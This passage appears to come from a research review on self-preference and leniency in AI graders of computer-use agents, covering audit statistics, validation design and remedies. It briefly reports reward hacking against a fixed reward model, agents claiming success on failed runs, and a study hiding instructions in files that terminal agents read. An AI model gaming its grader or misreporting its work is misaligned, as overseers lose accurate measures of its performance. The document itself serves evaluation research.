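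These calculations assume that the labels are right. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that the automatic checks of five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 10.7% had succeeded and another 4.7% came from broken tasks. Suppose 10.7% of the unrelated agent's labelled failures in the example were really successes. The grader would rightly pass 90% of those, so its apparent false pass rate for that agent would rise from 10% to about 19%, nearly the rate for the related agent. Careful human labels should contain fewer mistakes than automatic checks, but on the 84 AgentRewardBench runs in Li's sample that two experts labelled, the experts agreed only 89.3% of the time. Label errors can look like favouritism if they are more common in one agent's runs than in another's.

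### Getting more from each label

Running the grader on more unlabelled runs takes little effort, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it reduces only the uncertainty in the measured pass rate. The uncertainty in the grader's error rates depends on the human labels, so additional grader verdicts don't reduce it.

Prediction-powered inference is another way to combine the two. It starts with the grader's pass rate on all runs and adds the average difference between human label and verdict on the labelled ones:

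estimate = grader's pass rate + average of (human label − grader's verdict)

Suppose people label 30 of the related agent's runs and the grader assesses thousands more. The human labels alone would give the agent's success rate to within about 18 percentage points. The correction formula, using error rates from the same 30 runs, also gives about 18, so the grader's verdicts don't make the estimate more precise. Prediction-powered inference gives about 14, and PPI++, a refinement that weights the grader's verdicts by how informative they are, gives about 13.

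Lee and colleagues tested seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, and none was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one from the human labels alone. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the correction formula. However, PPI++ generally needs labels for the outputs of the agent under evaluation, so a developer can't substitute labels from an unrelated agent. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) adds that most of these methods assume a fixed sampling plan. A developer who uses earlier results to choose what to label next needs a method designed for that.

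Pairing saves more when the aim is to compare a related grader with an unrelated one. Suppose they pass 20% and 10% of the same agent's failures. If each grader assessed separate runs, people would have to label about 200 failures for each, or 400 in total. If both assess the same runs, every label serves twice, and runs on which the graders agree cancel out of the comparison. The number of failures needed is then about

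n = [1.96 × √d + 0.84 × √(d − g²)]² / g²

where g is the gap between the two false pass rates and d is the share of failures on which the graders disagree. Suppose both graders pass 8% of the failures, the related grader alone passes another 12%, and the unrelated grader alone passes another 2%. Then d is 14%, and about 110 labelled failures are enough. If the graders' mistakes were independent, d would be 26% and the comparison would take about 200, still half the original number.

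This comparison can't separate favouritism from general leniency without a second, unrelated agent. If each grader passes 10% of that agent's failures and the two disagree on 8% of those failures, detecting the ten-point difference in differences takes about 165 failures from each agent, or 330 labels. Using separate runs for each of the four combinations of grader and agent would take about 340 failures per combination, more than 1,300 in total. Pairing still can't reveal mistakes that both graders make.

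Comparing two agents on the same tasks requires two labels per task, one for each agent's run, but it prevents a difference in task difficulty from looking like a difference between agents. In Li's simulated audits of 80 such tasks, the judge's verdicts narrowed the interval for the agents' true difference by 13% on AgentRewardBench and 5% on SWE-bench. Two agents often succeed or fail on the same tasks, so only a minority of tasks help show which agent is better. On AgentRewardBench, judges also tended to be less accurate on those tasks.

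Crayton's study shows the advantage of labelling both sides of a comparison directly. For one pair of prompts, the reference labels on 300 matched cases gave a difference of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Correcting the automatic scores with error rates from a separate sample gave a difference of 3.2 points, with a much wider interval, from −14.6 to 19.7.

### Why a large set can still mislead

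A confidence interval accounts for chance in which runs people happened to label, but not for systematic differences between those runs and the ones the grader will assess later. For the correction formula, *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* requires labelled successes to represent later successes and labelled failures to represent later failures. Having the right share of failures in the labelled set is therefore not enough if they differ in kind from the later failures.

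Careful curation can make a human-labelled set understate self-preference bias. For OSReward, Sun and colleagues had annotators write about 1,500 instructions, then removed those that other annotators found ambiguous, impossible to answer or unsuited to the environment, leaving about 800. An automatic filter also discarded runs with severe technical problems before labelling. Removing ambiguous tasks makes sense for a benchmark, because they may have no correct verdict. But a related grader may interpret those tasks the same way the agent did. Suppose a grader passes 10% of an unrelated agent's failures. It also passes 10% of a related agent's failures on clear tasks, but 60% on ambiguous ones, which make up a fifth of that agent's failures. Its overall rate for the related agent is 20%. A set without ambiguous tasks would show 10% for both agents, however many runs it contained.

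The easy failures that Andrade and colleagues warn about have a similar effect. If half of the related agent's labelled failures are runs that got stuck in a loop, and the grader never passes those, a false pass rate of 20% on ordinary failures becomes 10% in the set. Choosing cases for difficulty has the opposite effect, making the grader look worse than it is. When Crayton oversampled difficult answers, the scorer's precision under a neutral prompt was 67%, compared with 96% in the balanced sample. Difficult cases help show how a grader fails, but they can't show how often it will fail in ordinary use.

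Labels collected on weaker agents' outputs may not apply to stronger agents. In Li's SWE-bench data, the agents solved between 20% and 78% of the issues, and the false pass rate of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model used as a judge, ranged from 2% to 69% depending on the agent. The judges passed the failures of more capable agents more often, even among failed attempts at the same issue. They passed failures from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 points more often than failures from the other half. Eight agents built with different software showed the same pattern on the same issues.

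These judges read code changes, not screenshots, and the data can't show that greater capability caused the extra false passes. But all 15 evaluators on AgentRewardBench also passed failures by Claude 3.7, the most successful agent, more often than failures by other agents. A developer who validated a grader on last year's agents should therefore expect it to pass a larger share of a stronger agent's failures, whether or not the grader and the agent are related.

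A change in the success rate is less of a problem if the grader's error rates stay the same. Suppose the unrelated agent improves from 50% to 80%. The grader now passes 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, of the agent's runs, and the correction formula recovers 80%. Prediction-powered inference with the old labels would still report 74%, because the grader's wrong passes and wrong fails cancelled out in the old set. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) tested a changed success rate on preference data. The correction formula stayed within 0.7 points of the truth on average, while a method that calibrates the judge's scores directly was off by up to 14 points. Lee and colleagues prove that the formula is robust to a changed success rate, but their proof assumes unchanged error rates. Li's results make that assumption doubtful for agents, since an agent that succeeds more often may also produce failures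 that look more like successes.

A labelled set can also become a less reliable test when developers use it repeatedly to improve the grader, as the Universal Verifier's designer did with his 140 runs. Suppose someone tests 20 prompts on the same 100 runs, and each prompt has a true agreement rate of 85%. If the prompts' mistakes were independent, the best would score about 92% by luck. Prompts for the same model share many mistakes, so the actual inflation would be smaller. No published study seems to have measured it for agent graders.

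Tuning can also increase favouritism while improving agreement. The example's 300 runs include about 14 false passes from the unrelated agent and three from the related one, so someone looking for errors to fix will mostly see the unrelated agent's. If a new prompt halves that agent's false pass rate to 5% and leaves the related agent's at 20%, pooled agreement rises from 89.5% to almost 92%, but the related agent's unearned lead grows from 5 points to 7.5.

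The largest change may come when a developer trains an agent against the grader. Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, used WebJudge to sort practice runs into successes and failures while generating training data for a computer-use agent. They report 90% agreement between WebJudge and people, but that figure doesn't measure how well WebJudge would judge runs by the trained agent. Their main result doesn't rely on it, because they tested the trained agent on OSWorld, which has state checks.

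Li cites two findings about training against other evaluators. Gao and colleagues (2023) found that when a model trains against a fixed reward model, its true performance eventually falls while its score keeps rising. Wen and colleagues (2025) found that training on human feedback can make people more likely to accept the trained model's wrong outputs. No published study seems to have measured a VLM grader's false pass rate before and after an agent trained on its verdicts.

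The share of failures a grader misses could change even though the grader stays the same. For example, a related agent fails 50 of 100 runs, and the grader catches 40 of those failures and misses 10. Training reduces the kind of failure the grader catches from 40 to 10, but the 10 it misses remain. The agent now succeeds in 80 runs, and the grader passes 72 of those and 10 of the 20 failures, so it reports a success rate of 82%. Correcting that figure with the error rates from before training gives 89%, which is further from the true rate of 80%.

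## Testing a related grader before relying on it

A developer can test a grader for favouritism by having it and an unrelated grader assess the same human-labelled runs from two agents, one related to the grader being tested and one not. The steps below are in order. Human labels account for most of the cost, so it helps to settle everything that affects them before labelling starts.

### Before collecting any runs

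The developer should first write down which decision the grader will inform and how much error that decision can tolerate. A team choosing between two agents needs the grader to rank them correctly, but a company publishing a success rate also needs the rate itself to be accurate. Suppose the team can tolerate a shift of two percentage points in an agent's measured success rate. If the agents fail on about 40% of tasks, the grader may pass up to five percentage points more of the related agent's failures than of an unrelated agent's, provided it treats their successes equally. The developer should set this limit before testing so that no one can choose it to fit the result.

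The next step is to record the base model, teachers, data filters and reward models behind every grader and agent in the test. Masoero counted two models as the same family if they came from the same developer. That rule is easy to apply, but under it an OpenAI grader would count as unrelated to Microsoft's Fara-7B, which was trained on OpenAI models' runs.

The unrelated grader should have no known tie to either agent. If it is related to the other agent, the measured difference combines both graders' favouritism. Bodhwani and colleagues compared Claude graders with GPT graders, and three of their 19 non-Claude agents ran on GPT models. Some of the excess they attribute to the Claude graders could therefore come from GPT graders favouring GPT agents, though probably not much, with only three such agents. A grader from a third company would avoid this problem.

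### Choosing the runs

The related and unrelated agents should attempt the same tasks with the same software and step limit, and they should be about equally capable. Graders tend to pass more of a strong agent's failures, so a large difference in ability can look like favouritism. Comparing against two or three unrelated agents is better than using just one, because any single agent may fail in unusual ways.

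The set also needs enough failures, which a random sample may not provide. *RITE* (2026), a benchmark of shopping agents that encounter faulty tools, checked its automatic evaluator against human labels on 100 runs. It reports 76% agreement, a kappa of 0.318, a precision of 97.1% and a recall of 75.3%, and describes the evaluator as conservative. These figures imply the following counts:

| | People: success | People: failure |
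|---|---|---|
| Evaluator: success | 67 | 2 |
| Evaluator: failure | 22 | 9 |

The evaluator rejected many runs that people accepted. But its high precision is weak evidence of how well it detects failures, because the sample contained only 11 failures. The evaluator passed two of them (18%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 48%).

The most useful failures for testing a grader are those the agent reports as successes, since graders rarely pass a run in which the agent gave up. A developer can sort the runs by the agent's closing statement and label a larger share of those where the agent claims success. The developer then has to weight the runs back to their normal proportions, since the surplus of these failures would otherwise overstate the false pass rate. Choosing runs by the related grader's verdict would be worse, because it would distort the rate the test is supposed to measure.

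Testers can also create failures deliberately. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) tested a verifier on 200 blinded cases, with one valid and one deliberately invalid example from each task. The verifier wrongly passed two cases and wrongly failed two. In *AgentVidBench*, An, Jang and colleagues (2026) took successful runs by a video-watching agent and deleted all evidence for one necessary step. The judge's score fell by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and in 73% of cases the judge lowered its rating of exactly the missing step.

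Deleting a step from a successful run is a good way to check whether a grader looks for evidence at all. A test for favouritism also needs natural failures, because a related grader might share an agent's misunderstanding of the task, and deleting a step doesn't reproduce that misunderstanding.

### Labelling and grading

The developer should freeze the graders' prompts and settings before looking at any human label. Otherwise, someone could adjust a prompt until the grader's judgments matched the labels and then report the match as a test. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* (2026) froze the prompts and settings of a proof verifier this way, along with the model outputs and the sampling plan.

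The same people should label both agents' runs, mixed in random order and without the agents' names. They need a written rule for success, and they shouldn't see any grader's verdict, explanation or rubric. In *RITE*, three people labelled each run, and the interface locked their answers before revealing the automatic verdicts. Its main result is agreement with these blind labels, and agreement after the reveal is reported separately. Blind labelling matters because annotators in the study by Rosset and colleagues moved toward the Universal Verifier's verdicts after seeing them.

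Rechecking the labels can still correct mistakes. To keep the review fair, reviewers should examine the labels' disagreements with each grader, along with some runs on which everyone agreed. The developer should keep the original labels and report results with both the original and revised sets.

Both graders then assess every run with the same prompt, screenshots and rubric. If one grader ran inside WebJudge and the other inside the Universal Verifier, differences between their judgements could come from the programs as well as the models.

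Where a task has a state check, the developer should run that too. If the check and the human label disagree, one of them needs another look. Once people have confirmed that a check is reliable, it can label thousands more runs with almost no extra effort. These runs can't replace open-ended tasks that have no state check, where a grader has more room to interpret the request as the agent did.

### The four rates

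Suppose the graders pass the following shares of the runs that people labelled as failures:

| | Related agent's failures | Unrelated agent's failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related grader | 20% | 14% | 6 points |
| Unrelated grader | 12% | 11% | 1 point |
| Difference | 8 points | 3 points | 5 points |

The related grader passes the related agent's failures more often than the unrelated grader does, by 8 percentage points. It is also 3 points more lenient with the unrelated agent, so the difference in differences explained earlier is 5 points of extra leniency toward the related agent.

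The 20% false pass rate has four parts. Eleven points are the unrelated grader's false pass rate on the unrelated agent, three come from the related grader's extra leniency, one comes from the related agent's slightly more convincing failures, and five come from favouritism. Removing the favouritism would still leave a false pass rate of 15%.

Chance could produce a five-point excess in disagreement. If the graders disagree on 16% of the related agent's failures and 11% of the unrelated agent's, with 200 failures from each, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 12 points. Reliably detecting a five-point difference would take about 820 failures from each agent. Few developers can label that many, but a smaller test can still detect a large bias like the one Pombal and colleagues found when GPT-5 judged its own programs.

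The excess could also arise because the two agents fail in different ways. If the related agent fails mostly on maps, and the related grader reads maps badly whichever agent produced the run, the excess doesn't come from their shared origin. Comparing only tasks that both agents failed reduces this problem but leaves fewer runs.

The subtraction also assumes that more convincing failures add the same number of points to both graders' rates. They might instead raise both rates by the same proportion. The related grader would then be expected to pass 14% × 12/11, or 15.3%, of its relative's failures, making the excess 4.7 points instead of 5. The gap between the two methods would be larger if the related agent were much stronger and the unrelated grader passed 24% of its failures. The expected rate for the related grader would then be 27% by subtraction and 30.5% by proportion, so an observed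 rate of 30% could mean a three-point excess or none. This is another reason to choose agents of similar strength.

If people mistakenly label some of the related agent's successes as failures, both graders will pass most of those runs, and the subtraction removes most of the error. Some error remains if one grader fails successful runs much more often than the other.

### The same test for successes

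A grader can also favour a related agent by recognising more of its successes. A strict grader might reject a correct but roundabout solution from another company's agent and accept one from a related agent because the grader would have solved the problem the same way.

Suppose the related grader wrongly fails 10% of the related agent's successes and 18% of the unrelated agent's, while the unrelated grader wrongly fails 15% and 16%. The difference in differences is (10 − 15) − (18 − 16) = −7 percentage points, so the gap in favor of the related agent is 7 points larger under the related grader than under the unrelated one.

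If both agents succeed on 60% of tasks, the related grader reports

related agent: 0.60 × 90% + 0.40 × 20% = 62.0%

unrelated agent: 0.60 × 82% + 0.40 × 14% = 54.8%

The related grader gives the related agent a lead of 7.2 points, while the unrelated grader gives it a lead of 1 point. Of the 6.2-point difference, 4.2 points come from successes and 2 from failures. A developer who tested only the false pass rate would have missed about two-thirds of the favouritism.

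### What the result means for each decision

The test on failures has four possible outcomes, which the table illustrates with invented rates. Each pair gives the share of failures that the grader passed, with the related agent's share first.

| Result | Related grader | Unrelated grader | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| General leniency only | 26% / 25% | 12% / 11% | 0 points |
| Excess for the related agent only | 9% / 3% | 4% / 3% | 5 points |
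| Both | 20% / 14% | 12% / 11% | 5 points |
| Neither | 4% / 3% | 4% / 3% | 0 points |

The related grader's rate for the unrelated agent, 25% in the top row, shows its general leniency. Comparing the two graders can miss this leniency, because both could be lenient. A result of "neither" is convincing only if the whole interval around the excess lies within the limit the developer set at the start. With few failures, an excess near zero is usually inconclusive.

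Favouritism is a greater danger than general leniency when ranking agents. General leniency shrinks the measured gaps between agents, but it preserves their order if it affects them all equally. The favouritism in the worked example could easily reverse the order. The related agent scores 62% when it succeeds on 60% of tasks, and the unrelated agent would have to succeed on about 71% to get the same score.

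Small biases matter too when competitors are close. Awuni and colleagues measured an average family preference of 6.7 points, which was larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard snapshot. This comparison gives only a sense of scale, because the two figures measure somewhat different things. In the team's own data, adding one judge from the same family as a candidate changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a balanced panel.

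A developer can also decline to rank agents whose scores are too close. When Bodhwani and colleagues skipped pairs whose score gap was within the grader's sampling noise, the error rate on close pairs fell from 31% to 14.8%. The rule left at least half of the close pairs unranked. It accounts only for random noise, so a developer using a related grader should also require the gap to exceed the estimated favouritism.

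The accuracy of a reported success rate depends on the grader's total error, whatever the cause. If the related agent fails 40% of the time, the grader that is equally lenient to all agents would add 10.4 points of wrong passes to the agent's score, while the grader that only shows favouritism would add 3.6. The grader with favouritism could therefore give the more accurate success rate, although it would be the worse choice for ranking agents. To correct the reported rate, a developer needs both of the grader's error rates for that particular agent.

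A related grader's bias can also distort decisions based on a pass mark, the score at which a run or an agent counts as good enough. If a company releases agents that average at least 5 out of 7, a related grader that adds 0.75 points would let through an agent that deserved 4.3. Bodhwani and colleagues recommend calibrating the pass mark with a judge from another family. One grader's pass mark can't simply be reused for another, since GPT-5.5 graded about 0.8 points lower than Claude Opus 4.8 overall. It is safer to choose each grader's pass mark from human-labelled runs, for example so that the grader passes at most 10% of failures, and to check that limit separately for each agent. A stricter pass mark also wrongly fails more successes, possibly more of the unrelated agent's than the related agent's.

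### Two validations from 2026

An and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 to score how well agents gathered evidence from videos, and Claude Opus 4.7 was also one of the agents. Their validation was more thorough than most. Two of the authors rated 100 runs without knowing which system had produced them, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.77. Three judges also scored the same 600 runs:

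| Judge | Mean score, correct answers | Mean score, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.922 | 0.456 |
| GPT-5 | 0.856 | 0.501 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.941 | 0.571 |

All 600 runs came from agents built on Gemini models. The Gemini judge gave the highest scores in both columns, but this could be family preference or general leniency. Separating the two would require subtracting scores for runs from another model family. There were no such runs, so half of the four-cell table is missing.

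In the main results for An and colleagues' own agent design, the version running on Claude Opus 4.7 got the highest evidence score, 0.79. The Gemini 2.5 Pro version got 0.77, although it answered more questions correctly (58% versus 54%). The small difference in evidence scores could be chance, or Claude may have gathered better evidence. Having the other two judges score the Claude agent's runs would help test for self-preference.

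Mavali, Pape and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, hid irrelevant instructions in the files and outputs that terminal agents encountered. For every run, they used a state check and a GPT-5.4 judge to determine whether the agent had carried out the instructions. The judge agreed with the state check on 95.3% of 814 runs, with a kappa of 0.907. It missed 24 of the 425 runs in which the agent had acted on the instruction and wrongly reported that the agent had done so in 14 others.

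Three of the ten agents were GPT models, but Mavali and colleagues report only the combined result. Based on their other figures, these three appear to have acted on roughly 160 of the hidden instructions. If all 24 misses came from them, the judge would have missed about 15% of the GPT agents' actions and none of the other agents', with the same overall agreement. There is no evidence that this happened, but a breakdown by agent would settle it without new labels. They also list the verifier's "ground truth" among the judge's inputs. If that included the result of the state check, the 95.3% isn't an independent validation.

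### What to publish and when to test again

A published agreement figure should come with enough detail for a reader to repeat the analysis.

| Publish | Reason |
|---|---|
| Successes and failures, passed and failed, for every pair of grader and agent | Readers can calculate any rate and see how few cases it rests on |
| The excess for failures and for successes, with intervals | An average over all agents can hide it |
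| Model versions, prompts and known ties between models | A reader may know of a relation that the developer missed |
| How the developer chose the runs, with any weights | Easy or difficult runs change every rate |
| Who labelled the runs, what they could see and how often they agreed | Labels given after seeing a verdict may repeat the grader's mistakes |
| The agents' scores from the unrelated grader | Readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the grader |

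Counts are especially important because papers use the same name for different rates. *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks* defines its false-acceptance rate as the share of accepted proofs that people rejected. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* instead uses the share of invalid cases that were wrongly passed. In the *RITE* sample, the first definition gives 2 out of 69 (3%) and the second gives 2 out of 11 (18%).

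One simple way to publish a related judge's results is to keep them out of the headline figures. Masoero's study of customer support bases those figures on three unrelated judges and reports the related judge's verdicts in a separate table.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the audit when there is a new judge or user simulator, when the pool of candidate agents changes, and when choosing between agents of nearly equal ability, rather than on a fixed schedule.

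After changing the grader's model, prompt or choice of screenshots, the developer can test it again on the runs people have already labelled. This takes so little effort that it is worth doing even after a small change. When An and colleagues paraphrased their judge's instructions, the average score moved by at most 0.036, but another grader may be more sensitive. If the developer has tuned the grader on those runs, the test also needs some newly labelled runs.

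A new agent always requires new labels because its failures may differ from the old agent's. A new version of the same agent does too, especially if the developer trained it on the grader's outputs or verdicts. That training can make an unrelated agent related to the grader, even if its base model and name stay the same. New kinds of tasks also require new labels, even when neither model has changed.

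## Ways to reduce the effect of a shared origin

A remedy can reduce a grader's false passes by making it stricter with every agent or by making it favour related agents less. In the earlier worked example, the related grader passed 20% of the related agent's failures and 14% of the unrelated agent's, an excess of 5 points after subtracting the unrelated grader's one-point difference. Suppose a new prompt lowers both of the related grader's rates by six points, to 14% and 8%. The excess is still 5 points. If the prompt halves both rates instead, to 10% and 7%, the excess falls to 2 points. Most experiments with agents report only the overall drop in false passes, which isn't enough to tell whether favouritism fell. The evidence on favouritism itself comes mainly from experiments with judges of text.

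### A grader from another family

The simplest remedy is to choose a grader with no known tie to the agent. Such a grader can't recognise the agent's writing as its own, and the writing should be less familiar to it. In the four-family study by Awuni and colleagues, judges gave their own family an average of 6.7 points more support than other judges did, which is a rough guide to how much switching could reduce the bias. Switching needs no extra model calls, but the unrelated grader may be less accurate.

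Switching to an unrelated grader doesn't remove general leniency. Andrade and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade runs by agents built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and UI-TARS-1.5, and it passed 36% of the failed runs. They conclude that using different models for grader and agent, or even an ensemble of different models, is not enough. Weaker graders also tend to be more lenient, so replacing a strong related grader with a weaker unrelated one could increase false passes.

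### Why three graders count for fewer

A panel of three graders reduces the effect of one grader's preference for a related agent, because that grader decides the verdict only when the other two disagree. If two unrelated graders each pass 12% of the agent's failures, and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on about 21% of those failures. If favouritism then raises the related grader's false pass rate by five percentage points, the panel's rate rises by only about one point. This works only if the agent's family has a single vote, since two related graders could outvote the third.

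Pombal and colleagues tested a majority vote of five judges, one from each of five families, on the formal writing instructions of IFEval. The panel was at least as accurate as its members and reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. Including good judges helped more than including many families.

Panels improve accuracy less than expected because models often make the same mistakes. Three independent graders that are each 88% accurate would reach 96% by majority vote. When Sun and colleagues combined their three best graders, the vote beat the best single grader by only about one point, at several times the cost. Agreement between their top graders was high, with a kappa of about 0.71.

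That kappa allows a rough estimate of how much the errors overlap. Suppose two graders are each 88% accurate and each pass about 45% of runs. With a kappa of 0.71, they disagree on about 14% of runs and are both wrong on about 4.8%. Independent graders would both be wrong on only 1.4%. The correlation between their errors is

ρ = (0.048 − 0.014) / (0.12 × 0.88) ≈ 0.32

and the number of independent graders that n such graders are worth is

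n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Three graders are therefore worth about 1.8 independent ones, and five are worth about 2.2. However many the developer adds, they are never worth more than 1/ρ, or about three. The formula applies strictly only to averaged scores, but a vote has much the same problem.

Sun and colleagues also report that on 99% of runs at least one grader in their pool was right. This is weak evidence that the pool grades well, because a grader that passes everything and one that fails everything would together reach 100%. Asking the same model to grade several times helps even less than adding models. In one of Andrade and colleagues' tests, a majority vote over repeated gradings raised the share of failures caught from 47% to 48%.

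### Correcting judges towards their average

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *UDA*, adjust the influence of each verdict instead of counting all votes equally. Their judges compare pairs of text answers, and each judge's verdicts produce a separate set of Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. After each comparison, the rating R of a model changes by

K × (r − p)

where r is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, p is the chance of winning that the current ratings imply, and K sets how much one result counts. A small neural network compares the two answers with each other and with the judge's own answer to the same prompt. It then chooses K and replaces r with a value between 0 and 1. For example, a win between equally rated models normally adds 16 points when K is 32. If the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network might choose K = 20 and r = 0.6, and the win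 would add only 2.

The network learns without human labels, through training that pulls each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings. Before the correction, judges rated their own answers from 21% below to 56% above the other judges' average. Afterwards, the range was 15% below to 4% above. The training itself causes some of this narrowing, because it rewards agreement with the average. Better evidence comes from 100 new prompts with human rankings, where the average correlation between judges and people rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

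Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can reinforce a bias most judges share and may make an unusually good judge slightly worse. Their study includes three models from the GLM line, whose shared preferences could shift the average. The method also doesn't transfer directly to grading agents' work, because a grader has no run of its own to compare with the agent's unless it also performs the task, and separate yes-or-no verdicts don't produce Elo ratings.

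### Hiding or rewording the agent's text

If a grader favours an agent's style, removing the agent's prose should help. In the earlier tests by Sun and colleagues, removing the reasoning lowered accuracy only a little, while removing the actions as well lowered it much more. A developer can therefore hide the reasoning from the grader with little loss of accuracy, but should keep the actions, along with the final answer if the user asked for information.

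Hiding the agent's commentary doesn't eliminate general leniency. Andrade and colleagues' graders received screenshots and descriptions of actions without any commentary, and the most lenient grader still passed 66% of failures. Neither of these experiments tests whether hiding the commentary reduces favouritism towards a related agent, because neither compares related and unrelated agents with and without it.

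Rewording the outputs before they are graded changes their style but keeps their content. In the preference leakage experiments on text, rewriting the answers roughly halved the measured preference. For an agent's run, the model that rewrites the text should be unrelated to both the agent and the grader. It must leave names, numbers, dates and typed commands unchanged, which a program can partly check. The rewriting model might still turn a hesitant claim into a confident one, so someone should compare a sample of the rewritten texts with the originals.

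### Deciding what success looks like first

The Universal Verifier writes its rubric before the model sees the run. Self-Grounded Verification, by Andrade and colleagues, applies the same principle with only one extra call. The grader first receives the task and the opening screenshot and describes what a successful run should look like. It then receives that description and the full run, and gives a verdict. The grader therefore judges by a standard it set before a plausible run could sway it.

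For the library question, the first step might require the agent to open the library's own page and look for closure notices. The agent that stopped at a cookie banner would then clearly fail to meet that requirement.

| Grader | Failures caught: before | After | Successes passed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 94% | 88% |
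| GPT-4.1 | 64% | 78% | 90% | 87% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44% | 54% | 92% | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 86% | 85% |

Accuracy rose in all 14 set-ups that Andrade and colleagues tested, but in 13 of them the grader also passed fewer of the real successes. Some of the successes it rejected are debatable. For example, an agent asked to buy the cheapest product of a certain type bought the first search result. The state check accepted the purchase, but the grader rejected it because the agent hadn't confirmed that the product was the cheapest.

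In another test, the grader gave an agent feedback during its run, and state checks decided the final result. On VisualWebArena, the agent completed 45% of tasks on its own, 46% with an ordinary grader and 54% with Self-Grounded Verification. Compared with the agent alone, runs with the ordinary grader used 1.5 times as many tokens, and runs with Self-Grounded Verification used 2.2 times as many.

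In one part of the study, a model probably graded its own runs. The VisualWebArena agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the results by benchmark match the averages for that model as the grader. The method lowered the false pass rate from 53% to 29% on VisualWebArena, and from 37% to 19% on OSWorld, where the agent was UI-TARS-1.5. It therefore seems to work when the grader and agent are the same model. The gap between the benchmarks also shrank from 16 points to 10, but this isn't evidence of less favouritism, because the benchmarks differ in tasks and agents.

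A grader that shares the model's misunderstanding can repeat it both when writing the description and when grading. In the calendar example, a grader that reads the month first would write that the appointment belongs on April 5, then pass the run. Having an unrelated model write the description might prevent this. Andrade and colleagues found that descriptions from weaker models helped stronger graders, and that descriptions also worked when the two models came from different families, so the model writing the description doesn't need to be as capable as the grader.

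### Learning the criteria from labelled runs

A developer can also derive the criteria from the judge's past mistakes. Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, start with a general rubric and use a Qwen2.5-7B judge to grade customer-service runs whose true outcomes are known from state checks. A model reads the runs that the judge got wrong, along with the correct labels, and revises the rubric. The final rubric is the revision that agrees best with a separate set of labelled runs. Its criteria include whether the agent verified the order and whether its tools ran without errors.

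On 62 new runs, the judge passed 9 of the 52 failures with the general rubric and 6 with the learned one. Quinn and colleagues describe this as roughly half as often, although it is a third fewer. The difference in agreement was not statistically significant. In one of the three runs that account for the drop, the booking tool reported that the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the flight was booked. The judge was a poor grader with either rubric, passing only 2 of the 10 successes. On a shopping benchmark, the number of wrong passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47.

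The agents ran on the same Qwen model as the judge, but the study had no unrelated agent for comparison, so it can measure leniency but not favouritism. Learned criteria could in principle reduce favouritism too, because labelled failures by a related agent reveal mistakes that the judge shares, but the training runs must include enough of those failures. If most of the labelled runs come from unrelated agents, the new criteria may correct the judge's errors on those agents and leave the related agent's advantage in place.

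### Smaller questions and visible evidence

Yang and colleagues report the clearest reduction in self-preference from a change of prompt. They ask the judge to compare two answers on one quality at a time instead of choosing an overall winner. They reason that a complicated overall judgment encourages a model to rely on a general impression, which a preference for its own answer can influence. The change reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% and needs no retraining. For a judge that picked its own answer 10 percentage points more often than the baseline, the average reduction would leave about 7 points. The result measures favouritism directly because the paired text answers were similar in quality, but it doesn't show what would happen with screenshots.

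Splitting a list of criteria into separate prompts may not help. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more self-preference when judges received one yes-or-no criterion per prompt than when they received the whole list. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to excuse a failure. Self-preference was much stronger when judges had to choose between two complete answers, so grading each run separately is better when possible.

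A model grading an agent can name the screenshot that supports each criterion and describe what it shows before giving a verdict. This makes it harder to accept a claim only because the agent wrote it. On OSReward's Hard subset, graders missed failures caused by misreading the screen more often than planning failures, which often show up in the agent's text. The Universal Verifier requires screenshot evidence of this kind, but its results don't show how much the evidence contributes on its own.

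Citing a screenshot doesn't help if the grader misreads it, and a related grader may misread it the same way the agent did. Andrade and colleagues attribute many of the errors that remained under their method to weaknesses in how models combine images and language. For important criteria, the developer can have an unrelated model transcribe the relevant part of the screen without seeing the agent's claim, then compare the two readings.

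### Training a grader to catch false successes

Sun and colleagues built their OS-Shepherd graders to be less lenient and inexpensive enough to use in training. Several strong vision-language models graded each practice run, using different selections of screenshots. The researchers kept the roughly 85% of runs with nearly unanimous verdicts and trained two Qwen models on the verdicts and written reasoning from these runs. They then used reinforcement learning on about 3,100 runs, mostly failed runs that the model graded as successful in its default answer but sometimes graded correctly when they sampled its answers at random.

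| Grader | Test set | False pass rate: before | After | False fail rate: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Shepherd-9B | OSReward | 40% | 14% | 1% | 13% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | Hard subset | 86% | 42% | 2% | 34% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | OSReward | 26% | 14% | 8% | 15% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | Hard subset | 63% | 40% | 16% | 31% |

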